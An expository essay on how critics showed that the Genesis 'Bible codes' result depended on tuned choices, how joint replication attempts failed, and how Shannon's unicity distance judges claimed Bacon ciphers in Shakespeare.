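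Suppose an experiment involves n yes-or-no choices and no two versions of it give exactly the same result. If reversing one choice strengthens the result, reversing it back weakens the result, so across all versions exactly half of these single changes weaken the result and half strengthen it. If the designer chose without regard to the result, roughly half of the n possible single changes to the experiment should usually weaken its result.

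How close the number of weakening changes should be to half depends on how the choices interact. McKay and colleagues used a model in which, if two changes each weaken the result, making both also weakens it. In this model, the number of weakening changes behaves like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses, with one toss per choice. With 100 choices, about 50 changes should weaken the result, and the chance that more than 60 would is only about 2 per cent. The real experiment fits the model only loosely, because some settings can take many values and some choices have a rationale. McKay and colleagues therefore declined to calculate a probability.

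The variations nearly always weakened the result. The experimenters measured how compactly two words sit on a cylinder by adding three squared distances, and McKay and colleagues tried 67 other reasonable formulas. None improved the permutation rank for either list. Nineteen improved the raw value of P4, the statistic that had given the published result, but all nineteen worsened its rank. A small change to the dates, writing the month of Cheshvan in its full form, Marcheshvan, made the second list's result 51 times weaker.

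Another setting was the limit on equidistant letter sequences (ELSs). The experimenters limited the search to an expected ten for each word, and they said they did this only to save computing time. The next table shows how many times weaker the best permutation rank becomes at other settings.

| Expected number of ELSs | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
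| First list | 7.0 | 1.6 | 1 | 2.9 | 8.3 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| Second list | 310 | 19.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 7.1 | 15.2 | 79 | 62 |

If the limit was only meant to save time, raising it should have given a more accurate result, but the result was much weaker. McKay and colleagues also ran the test on only the pairs of ELSs added when the limit rises from ten to twenty. These pairs had played no part in the published result, and neither list had a permutation rank better than 0.34.

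A few variations did strengthen the result. When the program used five cylinders for each word instead of ten, the second list's rank became about five times stronger. Gans argued that other unused improvements were evidence that the experiment had not been tuned. P1 counts distances of 0.2 or less, and he calculated that a cut-off of 0.5 would have made P1 about 7,000 times stronger for the first list. However, that change improves the first list's permutation rank by a factor of only about 2.5, and it does not improve the published result on the second list.

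The method was close to its best settings, even though the experimenters had fixed most of it before they compiled the second list. McKay and colleagues suggest that the choice of names could have indirectly caused this. If someone picks the names that do best under method A, some of them will do less well under method B. Switching to B then weakens the result, so method A looks tuned even if nobody tried B.

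### Would luck look the same?

One objection is that any extreme result tends to weaken when someone changes the experiment, an effect called *regression to the mean*. The schools with the best reading scores this year will, on average, score slightly lower next year, because some of them were lucky.

McKay and colleagues accepted that a lucky result would also tend to weaken when the measure was changed slightly, but Witztum couldn't use this as a defence because he claimed the result was not luck. McKay and colleagues argued that if Genesis really does place rabbis' names near their dates, there is no obvious reason why small changes to an arbitrary measure should weaken the effect more often than they strengthen it. This seems right for most of the changes they tried, although a real pattern could also weaken if the original measure happened to suit it unusually well.

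Witztum tried the method on other data and reported that it failed to detect the admitted tuning in the *War and Peace* list, and that it appeared to detect tuning in a list the critics had commissioned from an independent historian. In *The Analysis of Variations*, McKay replied that Witztum had only counted how many variations weakened each result. That count means little, because many variations are closely related and because it depends on how many values of each setting someone chooses to try. The shape of the curve as a setting changes is more informative. When McKay plotted the limit on ELSs, the *War and Peace* list had a minimum near ten, much like the published list, but the historian's list did not.

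Witztum's criticism led McKay to concede in 2002 that tuning the names might not fully explain why the variations weakened the published result so consistently. The measure may also have been tuned. It had changed between the first list and the second, and the program the experimenters later distributed does not reproduce the distances in their preprints. They had lost an earlier program, so McKay thought it impossible to say how much this mattered.

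The study of variations resembles *multiverse analysis*, a term that Steegen, Tuerlinckx, Gelman and Vanpaemel introduced in 2016. In a multiverse analysis, researchers run a study under every combination of reasonable choices and report all the results, so readers can see whether a finding depends on a particular combination. McKay and colleagues mostly changed one thing at a time, but they analysed a small multiverse of dates. Eight date forms give 2⁸ − 1 = 255 combinations with at least one form. The experimenters' combination was the best of all 255 on two of the four measures of success they examined, including the published one for the second list. It came third and sixth on the other two. McKay warned against reading this as a probability of 1 in 255, because some forms are much more common than others and a reasonable person would be more likely to choose them.

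### Two scores that were too close

The first list of rabbis had a P2 of 1.29 × 10⁻⁹, very close to the second list's 1.15 × 10⁻⁹. Even a genuine effect should vary more than this between samples.

McKay and colleagues pooled the 66 rabbis and repeatedly split them at random into groups of 34 and 32. One group's P2 was typically about 700 times the other's. The ratio for the real lists was 1.12, and fewer than one random split in a hundred produced values that close. Gans had run a similar experiment that paired the rabbis with cities, and there fewer than 0.2 per cent of random splits matched as closely as the two lists did.

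Someone who kept adjusting the second list until it did as well as the first, and then stopped, would produce this kind of agreement. Psychologists have found that scientists expect repeated experiments to agree more closely than they do, so such a person might not notice anything wrong. But the critics looked for an explanation only after noticing the similarity, and they were careful not to conclude too much from it.

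### The seventy nations

The nations experiment gives more direct evidence of selection. It used the names of Noah's descendants whom Genesis lists as the founders of seventy nations. The experimenters paired each name with phrases such as "language of Canaan" and reported probabilities of a few in a billion. One of the experimenters, Eliyahu Rips, had recommended the newer experiments to Bar-Natan, saying they involved no human input beyond the choice of a topic.

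The main part of the experiment used four phrases for each founder, naming his nation, country, language and script. The experimenters attributed the choice to the Vilna Gaon, an eighteenth-century rabbi who had written that nations differ in name, country, language and script. But Bar-Natan and colleagues noticed that the experimenters had changed two of the Gaon's four Hebrew words, replacing "name" with "nation" and using a different word for "language". Both replacements did very well, while "name" and the founder's name by itself did badly.

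Bar-Natan and colleagues then drew up 136 phrases of the same kind, such as "king of" and "army of", and scored them. The scores were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, as chance would predict, but three of the experimenters' four phrases came first, second and third. Someone picking four phrases at random from 50 would have a 1 in 4,900 chance of including the top three, and from 100 the chance would be 1 in 40,425. The critics gave these figures only for a sense of scale, since "nation of" is a more natural choice than "song of". Even so, natural phrases like "people of" and "king of" did not score well, and it is hard to see why someone who didn't know the scores would have avoided them.

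Bar-Natan and colleagues also found four phrases in the writings of Nachmanides, a thirteenth-century rabbi. They report that these phrases, spelled exactly as in the source, did 100 times better in *War and Peace* than the experimenters' four did in Genesis.

Gans replied with a test by an associate of Witztum's, who took the best four of the 136 phrases for each book and scored them with a different measure. Random simulations matched the score for *War and Peace* about 35 per cent of the time, but the score for Genesis only about 0.04 per cent. McKay objected that the associate had chosen this procedure after the data were known. The simulations also wrongly assumed both that the distances were independent and that they were evenly spread.

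### Letters lost in copying

A copyist destroys an ELS by adding or dropping a single letter anywhere between its first letter and its last. McKay and colleagues deleted letters from Genesis at random and ran the test again. Ten deletions usually removed the first list's result. For the second list, ten deletions weakened the result by an average factor of 4,000, and fifty removed it.

The experimenters used the Koren edition, published in 1962. The Leningrad Codex, the oldest complete Hebrew Bible, differs from it by 22 letters in Genesis, and with the codex's text the second list's best rank is about 1 in 800. Genesis fragments among the Dead Sea Scrolls differ from the modern text by between one letter in 1,200 and one in 20. Even the lower rate would mean about 65 differences over the whole book, and the scrolls were written centuries after the original.

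Gans correctly pointed out that this can't refute a pattern in the modern text. He also argued that since the codes exist, the text must contain few errors. That assumes the statistical result is sound, which is the point in dispute. Another suggestion is that today's codes are the remains of a more perfect set. If so, copying errors should have destroyed the longest ELSs first, because they span the most text, and the surviving evidence should lie mostly in the short ones. But when McKay and colleagues ignored ELSs that span more than 2,000 letters, the first list's result disappeared.

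### Did the compiler know which names would work?

Witztum's best defence is that Havlin chose the names without knowing which would strengthen the result. Without that knowledge, even arbitrary choices can't bias the result in favour of a code. As evidence, Witztum cited names that Havlin later said he had left out by accident or for reasons he could not recall. Seven of these could have affected the result, and adding them improved P2 by a factor of 20, so Havlin had evidently not picked every name that would help.

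This is some evidence against thorough tuning, but the factor of 20 is less impressive than it sounds. McKay gave each rabbi on the first list an extra "date" made of six random letters from Genesis. This improved P1 in more than 30 per cent of trials, and by a factor of 1,000 in about 1 per cent. The results for P2 were similar. The permutation rank is a better guide. With the seven names included, P4 ranked 18th in 100 million, compared with about 68th in the critics' run of the original list, roughly a fourfold improvement. Tuning also does not require every choice to be favourable. In *Codes in War and Peace*, McKay describes the bias as general but inconsistent, with some choices working against the experimenters.

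The records of Havlin's role are also unclear. In a lecture from about 1985, Rips said, "We took every possible variation we could think of", and did not mention Havlin. The preprints of 1986 and 1987 thank Havlin only for advice, and critics could find no clear statement crediting him with the names until about 1992. Witztum later said that he had checked the rabbis' dates and that Havlin had prepared only the names. But McKay reproduces two letters from 1997 in which Havlin says he alone checked the dates.

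Gans argued that fraud would have required Witztum, Rips and Havlin to conspire and risk their reputations. The critics did not accuse Havlin of fraud, and McKay thought Havlin could have honestly but mistakenly believed the experimenters had followed his advice. So the evidence for tuning does not depend on all three having conspired, but it does not show who made the biased choices.

The same lecture may refer to an earlier experiment. Rips described a list of 19 or 20 rabbis with entries at least three pages long, although the experimenters have always said that their first test used 34 rabbis with entries of at least three *columns*. The experimenters could have learned from a few unreported trials which kinds of names did well. Gans thinks that Rips misspoke, because Rips also mentioned about 150 pairs of names and dates. The list of 34 gives 152 pairs, while the shorter list gives only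 102. McKay replied that these counts assume Rips was already using the names he and his colleagues later published, and that the lecture mentions some different names.

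## Repeating the Genesis experiment under rules both sides accepted

Nobody can now reconstruct how the compiler of the Genesis lists chose each name, but a new experiment doesn't require knowing that. If Genesis places rabbis' names near facts about their lives, a historian who has never seen the published data should be able to compile new data that show the effect. The critics first tried this on their own, and one of them later joined a committee with supporters of the codes.

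### Names from a historian who had not seen the lists

McKay and colleagues enlisted Simcha Emanuel, a specialist in rabbinical history at Tel Aviv University. They told him which 32 rabbis were on the published list, asked him not to look at the experimenters' names, and left every decision about names and spellings to him. Emanuel consulted a second historian, David Assaf, and the two also corrected some of the dates. The historians' list was quite different from the published one. The best of its four permutation ranks was 0.233, far from significant.

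Emanuel next compiled names for 26 rabbis whose encyclopedia entries had been too short for the earlier lists. This was in effect the further sample that Diaconis had asked for in 1990 and never received. The best of its four ranks was 0.404. Neither figure is corrected for being the best of four. If the four ranks were unrelated, the best would fall below 0.16 half the time by chance.

The third repeat followed the original procedure more closely. McKay and colleagues redrew the published list from the encyclopedia, corrected the experimenters' mistakes, and ended up with 33 rabbis. They showed Emanuel the names and spelling rules from the experimenters' first list and asked him to follow the same practices. This time the best rank was 0.254.

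Emanuel's table still differed from the model in small ways. He used the Hebrew article sparingly, and he sometimes shortened "Rabbi" to a single letter. After McKay and colleagues pointed this out, he changed some entries, and the best rank improved to 0.017. The overall result was 0.066 after the correction for four statistics.

McKay and colleagues reported both versions and acknowledged that their intervention made the revised list less independent than the original. The disclosure mattered because anyone who asks for changes to a finished list can steer the result, and they suspected that something similar had happened in the Genesis experiment. If they had printed only one version, readers could not have known whether they had picked the more convenient one. Comparing the versions also shows how sensitive the test is, since changes to articles and abbreviations made the best rank fifteen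 times stronger.

The result of 0.066 is weak evidence for a code. It is about 4,000 times larger than the published 1 in 60,000, and it comes from P4, which the experimenters introduced only with their second list. With P1 and P2 alone the result is 0.108, and the test Diaconis proposed gives 0.647 or 0.743, depending on how it summarises the distances.

In another experiment, Bar-Natan, McKay and another critic, Alec Gindis, published their rules in advance. They paired the rabbis with their years of birth and death, and separately with the titles of their books, which they took mechanically from two encyclopedias. For the years, the best of six results was 0.050 on one list of rabbis and 0.053 on the other, about what six tries would produce by chance. The results for the book titles were weaker. Publishing the rules first prevented the critics from choosing whatever suited them, but they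 still made mistakes. Witztum found at least 11 wrong dates among 66, including one that put a rabbi's death 48 years before his birth. McKay replied that the experiment still failed after he and his colleagues corrected the errors.

### Pairing the rabbis with cities

Gans, a supporter of the codes, ran his own repeat in 1990. He paired the names of all 66 rabbis from the two lists with their cities of birth and death, and the true pairing ranked about 6 in a million. He argued that picking names because they lay near the dates would not explain why they also lay near the cities.

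The cities' names might appear to fit the code if someone had chosen their spellings to suit it. Gans got his list of cities from Zvi Inbal, a chemist who lectured on the codes. Foreign towns can often be spelled several ways in Hebrew. Szpiro (2006), in *Bible Codes*, gives the example of a German town that a writer could render as Regensburg, Regenspurg or Regenspurk. In 1997 critics pointed out that many of Inbal's spellings matched neither of the encyclopedias he had used.

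Gans spent two years checking. He obtained a detailed set of rules from Inbal and asked rabbis, religious judges and experts in writing divorce documents, which must spell the name of the town correctly, about them. None of them told him a rule was wrong. He and a colleague, Nachum Bombach, then applied the rules themselves and again got 6 in a million.

McKay objected that many of the rules were neither right nor wrong. An expert might accept a rule to use only a city's correct name, but might equally accept one that also allowed common acronyms. The choice between those two rules changed Gans's result by a factor of 60 because of one word. Gans and Bombach had also seen Inbal's list, so they couldn't apply the rules blind. To test whether the rules were objective, Gans would have needed an expert to write a complete set of rules without knowing Inbal's.

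Barry Simon, a mathematician at Caltech, designed a simpler repeat. Paid assistants in Israel copied, without changing the spelling, every city that an encyclopedia listed as a place where a rabbi was born, died, lived, worked or studied. The first two rows of the table give the best of four ranks. The last row follows Gans in using only cities of birth and death, combining the lists, scoring with P4 alone, and allowing two prefixes that mean "community of".

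| Version | Margaliot's encyclopedia | *Encyclopedia Hebraica* |
|---|---|---|
| All cities, first list of rabbis | 0.133 | 0.324 |
| All cities, second list of rabbis | 0.324 | 0.052 |
| Gans's procedures, both lists | 0.550 | 0.117 |

Gans replied that Simon had used the wrong names. About half of the cities on Gans's own list had a Jewish name as well as a secular one, and Margaliot often gave the secular one. Gans compared this to looking for the rabbis' dates in English. McKay answered that if half the names were right, the test should still have found a weaker effect, with a rank of perhaps a few in a thousand or at worst a few in a hundred. The 0.052 in the table is weak evidence of such an effect, because it is the smallest of sixteen ranks and chance would often produce one as low. Witztum also found errors in Simon's data, but correcting them did not improve the result.

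### A committee with both sides on it

The Hebrew University of Jerusalem then hosted a joint investigation. *Findings of the Committee to Investigate the Gans-Inbal Results* (Aumann and Furstenberg, 2004) dates the committee to 1996, although other accounts put it a year or two later. The table summarises the members' leanings, based mostly on Bar-Natan's description in *Why the "impartial" committee keeps under wraps the results* (The Panda's Thumb, 2004).

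| Member | Field | Position on the codes |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Aumann (chair) | Economics, mathematics | Pushed for the research and its publication |
| Hillel Furstenberg | Mathematics | Co-wrote a supportive letter in 1989 |
| Eliyahu Rips | Mathematics | Co-author of the Genesis experiment |
| Isaak Lapides | Chemistry | No stated view; Rips invited him |
| Dror Bar-Natan | Mathematics | Critic |

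The two sides couldn't agree on one protocol, so the committee ran two experiments. Bar-Natan proposed the "fresh" experiment, which kept only Gans's idea of matching rabbis with places. One expert listed the places that mattered in each rabbi's life, and the protocol set no spelling rules. Rips proposed the "replicative" experiment, which stayed close to Gans's design but used human experts instead of encyclopedias. One expert would identify the places of birth and death, another would supply the names of the Jewish communities there, and a third step would settle the spelling. Dividing the work this way made it hard for any one person to steer the result.

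Bar-Natan (2002), in *The Gans Report*, describes further precautions. Furstenberg, whom the other committee members considered the most objective, selected the experts and kept their identities secret from the rest of the committee until after the experiments. Nobody told the experts how the committee would analyse their data. According to McKay, in *The rise and fall of the Gans experiment*, both camps provided money to pay the experts, including Gindis and Aish HaTorah, a Jewish organisation that promoted the codes. A positive result required a rank below 0.001, a threshold about 170 times weaker than the result Gans had reported.

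In July 2002 McKay computed the ranks, and Witztum confirmed them to within the expected sampling error. The true pairing ranked 463,406 in a million in the fresh experiment and 578,075 in the replicative experiment, about as well as a typical random pairing.

McKay's page gives 0.463 and 0.617. The two figures for the replicative experiment, 0.578 and 0.617, presumably come from slightly different versions of the data or the calculation. Sampling error can't explain the gap, since a sample of a million re-pairings should estimate a rank to within about 0.001. Neither figure is close to 0.001, and Aumann and Furstenberg's official report concluded that both tests had failed to confirm the code.

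That report did not come out until 2004. The Panda's Thumb suspected that the members who favoured the codes would rather forget the results than publish them. But Aumann and Furstenberg, the two who signed the negative report, had both supported the research.

### The quarrel over the data

Nobody else signed, because Rips and Bar-Natan had resigned before the final meeting and Lapides refused. Lapides gave his reasons in one of four commentaries that Aumann and colleagues published separately. He complained mainly that the committee's representatives had ignored its instructions and accepted careless work.

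In the replicative experiment, the expert on community names received his instructions orally instead of in writing. He supplied "Moravia", which is a region, and exceeded the limit of three names for 18 places. The representatives then brought in three more experts whom the protocol did not mention, and later could not remember exactly what they had asked them to do. The expert on places of birth and death confused Rabbi Shalom Sharabi with Rabbi Shalom Shabazi, and Lapides counted 14 cases in which his sources did not support his answers. The expert conceded six errors. The final list also left out one rabbi and gave three places of burial instead of places of death.

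In the new experiment, the protocol called for two lists, one of localities and one of Jewish communities, along with suitable prefixes. The expert delivered only the localities, without prefixes or sources. The protocol also included no method for scoring two lists. After the data had arrived, Aumann decided to use the plain names.

Furstenberg, who had run the data collection, explained that some of the instructions were unworkable. If he told an expert which period a community name should come from, the expert could often guess the rabbi. The spelling rules required knowing how each name was pronounced, but the experts could usually work that out only from the spelling, so he asked three historians of different regions which spellings were dominant in the documents. He gave instructions orally because they were subtle and he wanted to be clear.

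Witztum says he objected to the errors as soon as he saw the lists, and said he would not take part until someone had verified the data. Aumann agreed that there were serious flaws but felt bound to complete the protocol. Witztum eventually supplied his calculations in return for a chance to explain the problems. He argued that the replicative experiment could have failed either because Gans's result depended on a favourable choice of names or because the experts' mistakes hid a real effect, and that the committee had no way to tell which.

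Witztum then repaired the fresh list himself. He added three names of Jewish communities and two prefixes, and applied the spelling rules meant for the replicative experiment. The best of the four ranks he reported was 0.0006, which is below the committee's threshold, but correcting for four ranks raises it to 0.0024, which is above it. More importantly, he made these repairs after the original result was known. When Aumann had asked both sides about the missing prefixes, Witztum had answered that it was too late for new decisions because both sides already had the data. That objection was sound, and it applies equally to his own repairs.

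### How much a failed test should count

Aumann accepted that a significance test can't prove there is no code, because another design might still find one, but he held that a failed repeat is evidence against the original finding. He counted the experts' mistakes among the design's random elements, much like the choice of random numbers, and did not see how he could have improved the design beforehand. He argued that even if the errors disqualified the experiments, everyone would only return to their initial estimate, and his had been that the codes were wildly improbable.

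A short calculation makes his point more precise. Let π be the chance that the experiment would have passed if the code were real. The threshold allowed a false positive one time in a thousand, so after a failure

new odds of a code = old odds × (1 − π) / 0.999

If the experiment had a 90% chance of detecting a real code, its failure should cut the odds of a code by a factor of ten. If the data were so bad that the chance was only 10%, the odds should fall by about a tenth. If the data were worthless, the odds should not change. Witztum and the committee were therefore disagreeing about how likely the experiment was to detect a real code, and the committee had no estimate of that.

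McKay later ran a check that comes close to providing one. He scrambled the letters in a share of the place names in Gans's data and recalculated the rank, repeating this ten times for each share he tried. He got results as poor as the committee's only with an error rate he called impossibly high, much larger than the differences between the committee's data and Gans's.

This assumes that errors fall on names at random, but a few names can account for most of a result. McKay therefore also separately scored the names on which the two sources disagreed. The names that appeared only in Gans's data ranked 4 out of a million. Those that appeared only in Furstenberg's data, which included some alternative spellings he had generated himself, ranked 996,092 out of a million.

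The names Gans didn't use ranked worse than nearly all the random pairings, as we'd expect if someone had kept the names that scored well and dropped those that scored badly. A supporter could argue that these other names were simply mistakes, but mistaken names should rank somewhere in the middle, as random ones would. A rank this poor occurs by chance about once in 250 tries, so McKay presented it as some support for selection, not as proof.

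Furstenberg saw that even with better data, a supporter could always say that a failed experiment had looked for the wrong thing, because nobody knows which events a divine author would have chosen to encode, or in what form. The committee's result counts against Gans's specific claim much more than against codes in general. Aumann had expected from the start that it would persuade almost nobody who hadn't already made up his mind. He had wanted to settle the question for himself, and ended up thinking the codes improbable.

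### What the protocol was missing

Furstenberg challenged the codes' supporters to design an experiment that could decisively support or refute the codes. He thought the committee's design was close to the best possible, but its problems suggest several improvements.

One is a positive control, for which the committee could have asked an outsider to alter letters in another Hebrew text so that some of the rabbis' names fell near their cities, with an effect about as strong as the one Gans reported. If a test using the experts' list had found this planted code despite the list's errors, Witztum could not have blamed those errors for the failure in Genesis. If the test had not found it, the critics would have had to concede that the Genesis failure meant little.

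The committee could have used the same altered text to set an agreed limit on errors. It could have scrambled 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the names to find the point at which the planted code disappeared. An independent scholar could then have checked a random sample of the experts' entries against their sources and sent the list back if it contained more errors than the limit allowed. Without such a limit, supporters could claim that any mistake invalidated the test, while critics could dismiss mistakes however many there were.

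The committee had written instructions, which would have left a record of what each expert was asked to do, but it dropped some of them because they didn't work. A trial run with a few rabbis who weren't on the list would probably have exposed the problems with historical periods and pronunciation in time to rewrite the rules. It might also have shown that nobody had decided how to score two lists with prefixes.

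Finally, both sides should have approved the data before anyone scored them. This would have been hard to enforce because the text of Genesis and the method were public, so either side could have scored the list in private before deciding whether to object to, say, the spelling of Venice. The committee could have made private scoring harder by showing both sides the place names without the matching rabbis, and having a separate scholar check where each rabbi was born and died. Once both sides had signed, the list would have been final, including any mistakes they had missed.

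## Ciphers claimed in Shakespeare and the length a decoding needs

The Genesis experimenters claimed that related words cluster in the text, but they never produced a readable sentence. People who look for ciphers in Shakespeare have produced many, often saying that the philosopher and statesman Francis Bacon wrote the plays. A decoder with enough freedom can get a sentence out of almost any text, so a sentence isn't necessarily better evidence than a permutation rank, even though random letters hardly ever spell one. Whether a readable decoding proves that a message was there depends on how much freedom the decoder had and how long the message is.

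### Donnelly's numbers and Gallup's typefaces

In the 1880s Ignatius Donnelly, a Minnesota politician, picked words out of Shakespeare's plays with a system of page numbers, word counts and "root numbers". According to Time's *Scrambled Ciphers & Bacon*, this gave him a sentence in which "Seas ill" (Cecil) says that neither "More low" (Marlowe) nor "Shak'st spurre" (Shakespeare) wrote a word of the plays. Soon after he published, another scholar used his methods to get the opposite answer, "Master Will I Am Shak'st spurre writ the play," so neither message is evidence of who wrote them.

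Bacon really did invent a cipher, which Sherman (2010), in *How to Make Anything Signify Anything*, dates to the late 1570s, although Bacon did not explain it in print until 1623. Each letter of the secret message becomes a group of five a's and b's, so that A is aaaaa, B is aaaab, and so on. The writer then takes an innocent text five times as long as the message and prints it in two slightly different typefaces, one for a and one for b. In Bacon's own example, "fly" becomes aabab ababa babba. With bold type for the b's, the printed text reads:

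Do **n**o**t** g**o** t**i**l **I** c**om**e

A spy who saw only the visible words would stay, and one who knew the cipher would flee.

The printers of Shakespeare's First Folio, published in 1623, used an odd mixture of letterforms. Elizabeth Wells Gallup, a schoolteacher from Michigan, sorted these into a's and b's and read off long messages, which she first published in 1899 in *Concerning the bi-literal cypher of Francis Bacon discovered in his works*. According to these messages, Bacon had written the works of Shakespeare, Marlowe and Spenser, and was the secret son of Queen Elizabeth.

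George Fabyan, a rich textile merchant, gave Gallup a staff at Riverbank, his private research estate near Chicago. William Friedman, a plant geneticist there, photographed old books for her, and Elizebeth Smith, who had studied English literature, helped with the deciphering. Friedman and Smith married in 1917 and became two of the leading American codebreakers of the century.

### The Friedmans' tests

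Friedman and Friedman (1957) went through the claimed ciphers one by one in *The Shakespearean Ciphers Examined*. People in Shakespeare's time often used ciphers, so the Friedmans did not rule them out in advance. They required a decoded message to make sense and be grammatical, although it need not be true. The key had to be unambiguous, and a decoder had to be able to apply the rules without bending them. Two cryptanalysts working independently should then reach the same answer.

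Some hidden messages easily satisfy the Friedmans' rules. *A Demonstrably Valid Cipher* applies those rules to *Hypnerotomachia Poliphili*, a book printed in 1499. The decorated first letters of its chapters, read in order, spell a Latin sentence meaning "Brother Francesco Colonna madly loved Polia." Anyone who reads the letters this way will get the same sentence, because the method involves no choices.

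Gallup's method left a great deal to her judgment. By the time the Friedmans married, according to *a hidden heroine* (2023), they had worked out that Elizabethan printers reused worn and damaged type, which produced random variation, and that Gallup's way of identifying the two forms was biased. They later described her decoding as a kind of collaboration between decipherer and text, in which she had a limited choice at every letter. She need not have been dishonest, since someone who has just deciphered "Queen Eliza" will tend to see the next few doubtful letterforms as the ones that spell "beth".

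The Friedmans also used claimants' own methods to argue against their claims. In 1938 an economist, Wallace Cunningham, sent a publisher a book of stories he had found in the plays with what he called a Masonic code. The publisher passed it to William Friedman. Time reports that Friedman used the same code to extract "Dear Reader, Theodore Roosevelt is the true author of this play", followed by Bacon's confession that he had stolen it. Like the critics' tuned list of rabbis for *War and Peace*, this showed that the method could produce a message where there was clearly none to find.

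Another Baconian numbered the letters of the 24-letter Elizabethan alphabet and noticed that BACON adds up to 2 + 1 + 3 + 14 + 13 = 33 and FRANCIS BACON to 100. The Friedmans pointed out that WM. FRIEDMAN also adds up to 100.

William and Elizebeth Friedman knew that Bacon's cipher works when someone has actually used it. NSA's *Elizebeth S. Friedman* describes an italicised phrase in their book in which they hid "I did not write the plays. F. Bacon." In 1918 William arranged a group of army officers and Riverbank staff for a photograph so that those facing the camera stood for a's and those looking away for b's. The picture spells "Knowledge is power", except that they were four people short and one soldier looked the wrong way. The message is still readable because everyone else in the picture clearly stands for an a or a b.

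### Did the Friedmans once endorse the cipher?

The Francis Bacon Society's *Bacon's Ciphers Re-examined* accuses the Friedmans of hypocrisy. Riverbank issued anonymous pamphlets declaring Gallup's cipher demonstrable beyond doubt, and the Society says the Friedmans wrote them, never admitted it, and attacked the cipher only after Gallup and Fabyan were dead. It adds that two other experts confirmed Gallup's findings: J. A. Powell, who served in US military intelligence, and François Cartier, who ran the French army's cipher service.

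Some evidence supports this. Sherman found William Friedman's signature on many of Riverbank's studies of Elizabethan letterforms. He also thinks Friedman helped make most of its "alphabet classifiers", which were templates for sorting printed letters into a's and b's. So Friedman helped produce material that promoted the cipher, although this doesn't show that he wrote the endorsements.

In a 1976 interview released by NSA (2015), Elizebeth Friedman said that at Riverbank she did what she was told, and that if the work was meant to prove some proposition, the staff set out to prove it. She also said the staff wrote the cryptology manuals together, with no one person credited. She was 84 and had an obvious interest in the matter, but her account fits the circumstances, since Fabyan employed the Friedmans and wanted Gallup to be right. Even *Friedman*, a chapter by a later author sympathetic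 to the Baconian case, accepts that the Friedmans were right about the old ciphers and that Fabyan had deceived them.

If the Friedmans did write the pamphlets, they should have said so in 1957. But their authorship would mean only that two junior employees changed their minds, and the case against Gallup's cipher doesn't depend on what they used to believe.

The two other endorsements matter more, because agreement between independent decoders was one of the Friedmans' tests. Powell held a post at Riverbank, so he was hardly independent. Cartier's support would be good evidence if he had sorted the printed letters into a's and b's himself, without seeing Gallup's. If he started from hers, he would have got her message, because turning groups of five into letters is easy.

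### How long a message has to be

The Friedmans' rules don't specify how much freedom is too much, but Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had addressed that question in 1949. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, he worked out roughly how much text a codebreaker needs before a cryptogram has only one sensible solution.

His result comes from counting. A 26-letter alphabet can carry log₂ 26 ≈ 4.70 bits per letter, so there are 2^(4.70N) strings of N letters. Shapiro, in *A Brief Guide to the Authentication of Cryptanalytic Claims*, takes English to be 75 per cent redundant. That leaves about 1.17 bits of information per letter, so only about 2^(1.17N) of the strings are sensible text.

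A wrong key turns a cryptogram into something like a random string. The chance that it gives sensible English is therefore

2^(1.17N) / 2^(4.70N) = 2^(−3.53N)

Let H(K) be the *entropy of the key*, which for equally likely keys is the base-2 logarithm of their number, and let R be the redundancy per letter, here 3.53 bits. The expected number of wrong keys that give sensible English is then

2^(H(K) − RN)

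This falls to one when N = H(K)/R. That length is the *unicity distance*:

U = H(K) / R

In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet stands for another letter throughout the message. There are 26! possible keys, so H(K) = log₂ 26! ≈ 88.4 bits, and

U = 88.4 / 3.53 ≈ 25 letters

With 20 letters of ciphertext, the formula predicts about 230,000 wrong keys that give readable text, though many of them give the same text because a short message doesn't use the whole alphabet. With 25 letters, it predicts about one. Shannon estimated that a solution becomes unique at about 27 letters. He compared this with actual cryptograms and reported that those with 30 letters nearly always had a single solution, while it was usually easy to find several for those with 20.

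A readable solution at the unicity distance is still quite likely to be wrong. James Reeds, a cryptologist, proposed a safety margin of 20 extra bits, which raises the requirement to (88.4 + 20)/3.53, or about 31 letters. Shapiro reports that this gives 99.8 per cent confidence that no false solution exists. He suggests that a wider margin of 50 per cent, which requires about 38 letters, might be wiser because estimates of redundancy are imperfect.

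Shannon thought a solution trustworthy if the text was considerably longer than the unicity distance, and highly suspicious if it was about the same length or shorter. His examples of doubtful solutions were those proposed for the Bacon–Shakespeare ciphers and for the "Roger Bacon" manuscript, now better known as the Voynich manuscript.

People who claim to have found a cipher often calculate the probability that chance would produce the exact sentence they found, which is always extremely small. Shapiro points out that they should instead count every sentence they would have accepted. The factor 2^(1.17N) does this by counting all sensible messages of that length. *A Demonstrably Valid Cipher* makes the same mistake with the 1499 acrostic, but the acrostic survives the proper calculation. Searching a thousand places for a message would add only 10 bits of key and require 3 letters, and the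 acrostic's sentence has 38.

### What each liberty costs

Any choice left to the decoder acts as part of the key. A choice among n equally likely options adds log₂ n bits, and the bits from independent choices add up. Shannon treated uncertainty about the type of cipher in the same way. A codebreaker who can't tell which of three types is in use has 1.6 more bits of key to determine, which takes less than half a letter of extra text. Choices that recur at every letter add far more bits, because their number grows with the message.

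Shapiro discusses a sixteenth-century French dialogue, *Contramours*, published under a false name. The first letters of a fourteen-line poem at the front spell THOMAS SEBILLET. Suppose the book has five such poems and a searcher would also have accepted a name in the last letters of the lines. The table shows what happens when the searcher may also start further in, at any of ten positions.

| Rule | Possible readings | Key bits | Unicity distance |
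|---|---|---|---|
| Either end of the lines, in any of five poems | 10 | 3.3 | 1 letter |
| The same, starting equally far in on every line | 100 | 6.6 | 2 letters |
| The same, starting anywhere on each line | 10¹⁵ | 49.8 | 14 letters |

The same fourteen-letter name is very strong evidence of the author's identity under the first two rules, but almost no evidence under the third.

Anagram decodings need especially long texts. Both Bacon and Shakespeare used the word "honorificabilitudinitatibus", and one Baconian rearranged its 27 letters into Latin for "These plays, produced by Francis Bacon, guarded for themselves." Allowing for repeated letters, there are about 10²² ways to arrange them, or 73 bits. Rearranging letters doesn't change their frequencies, so Shannon used a lower redundancy for such ciphers, equivalent to about 2 bits per letter. Dividing 73 by 2 gives a unicity distance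 of about 37 letters, ten more than the word contains.

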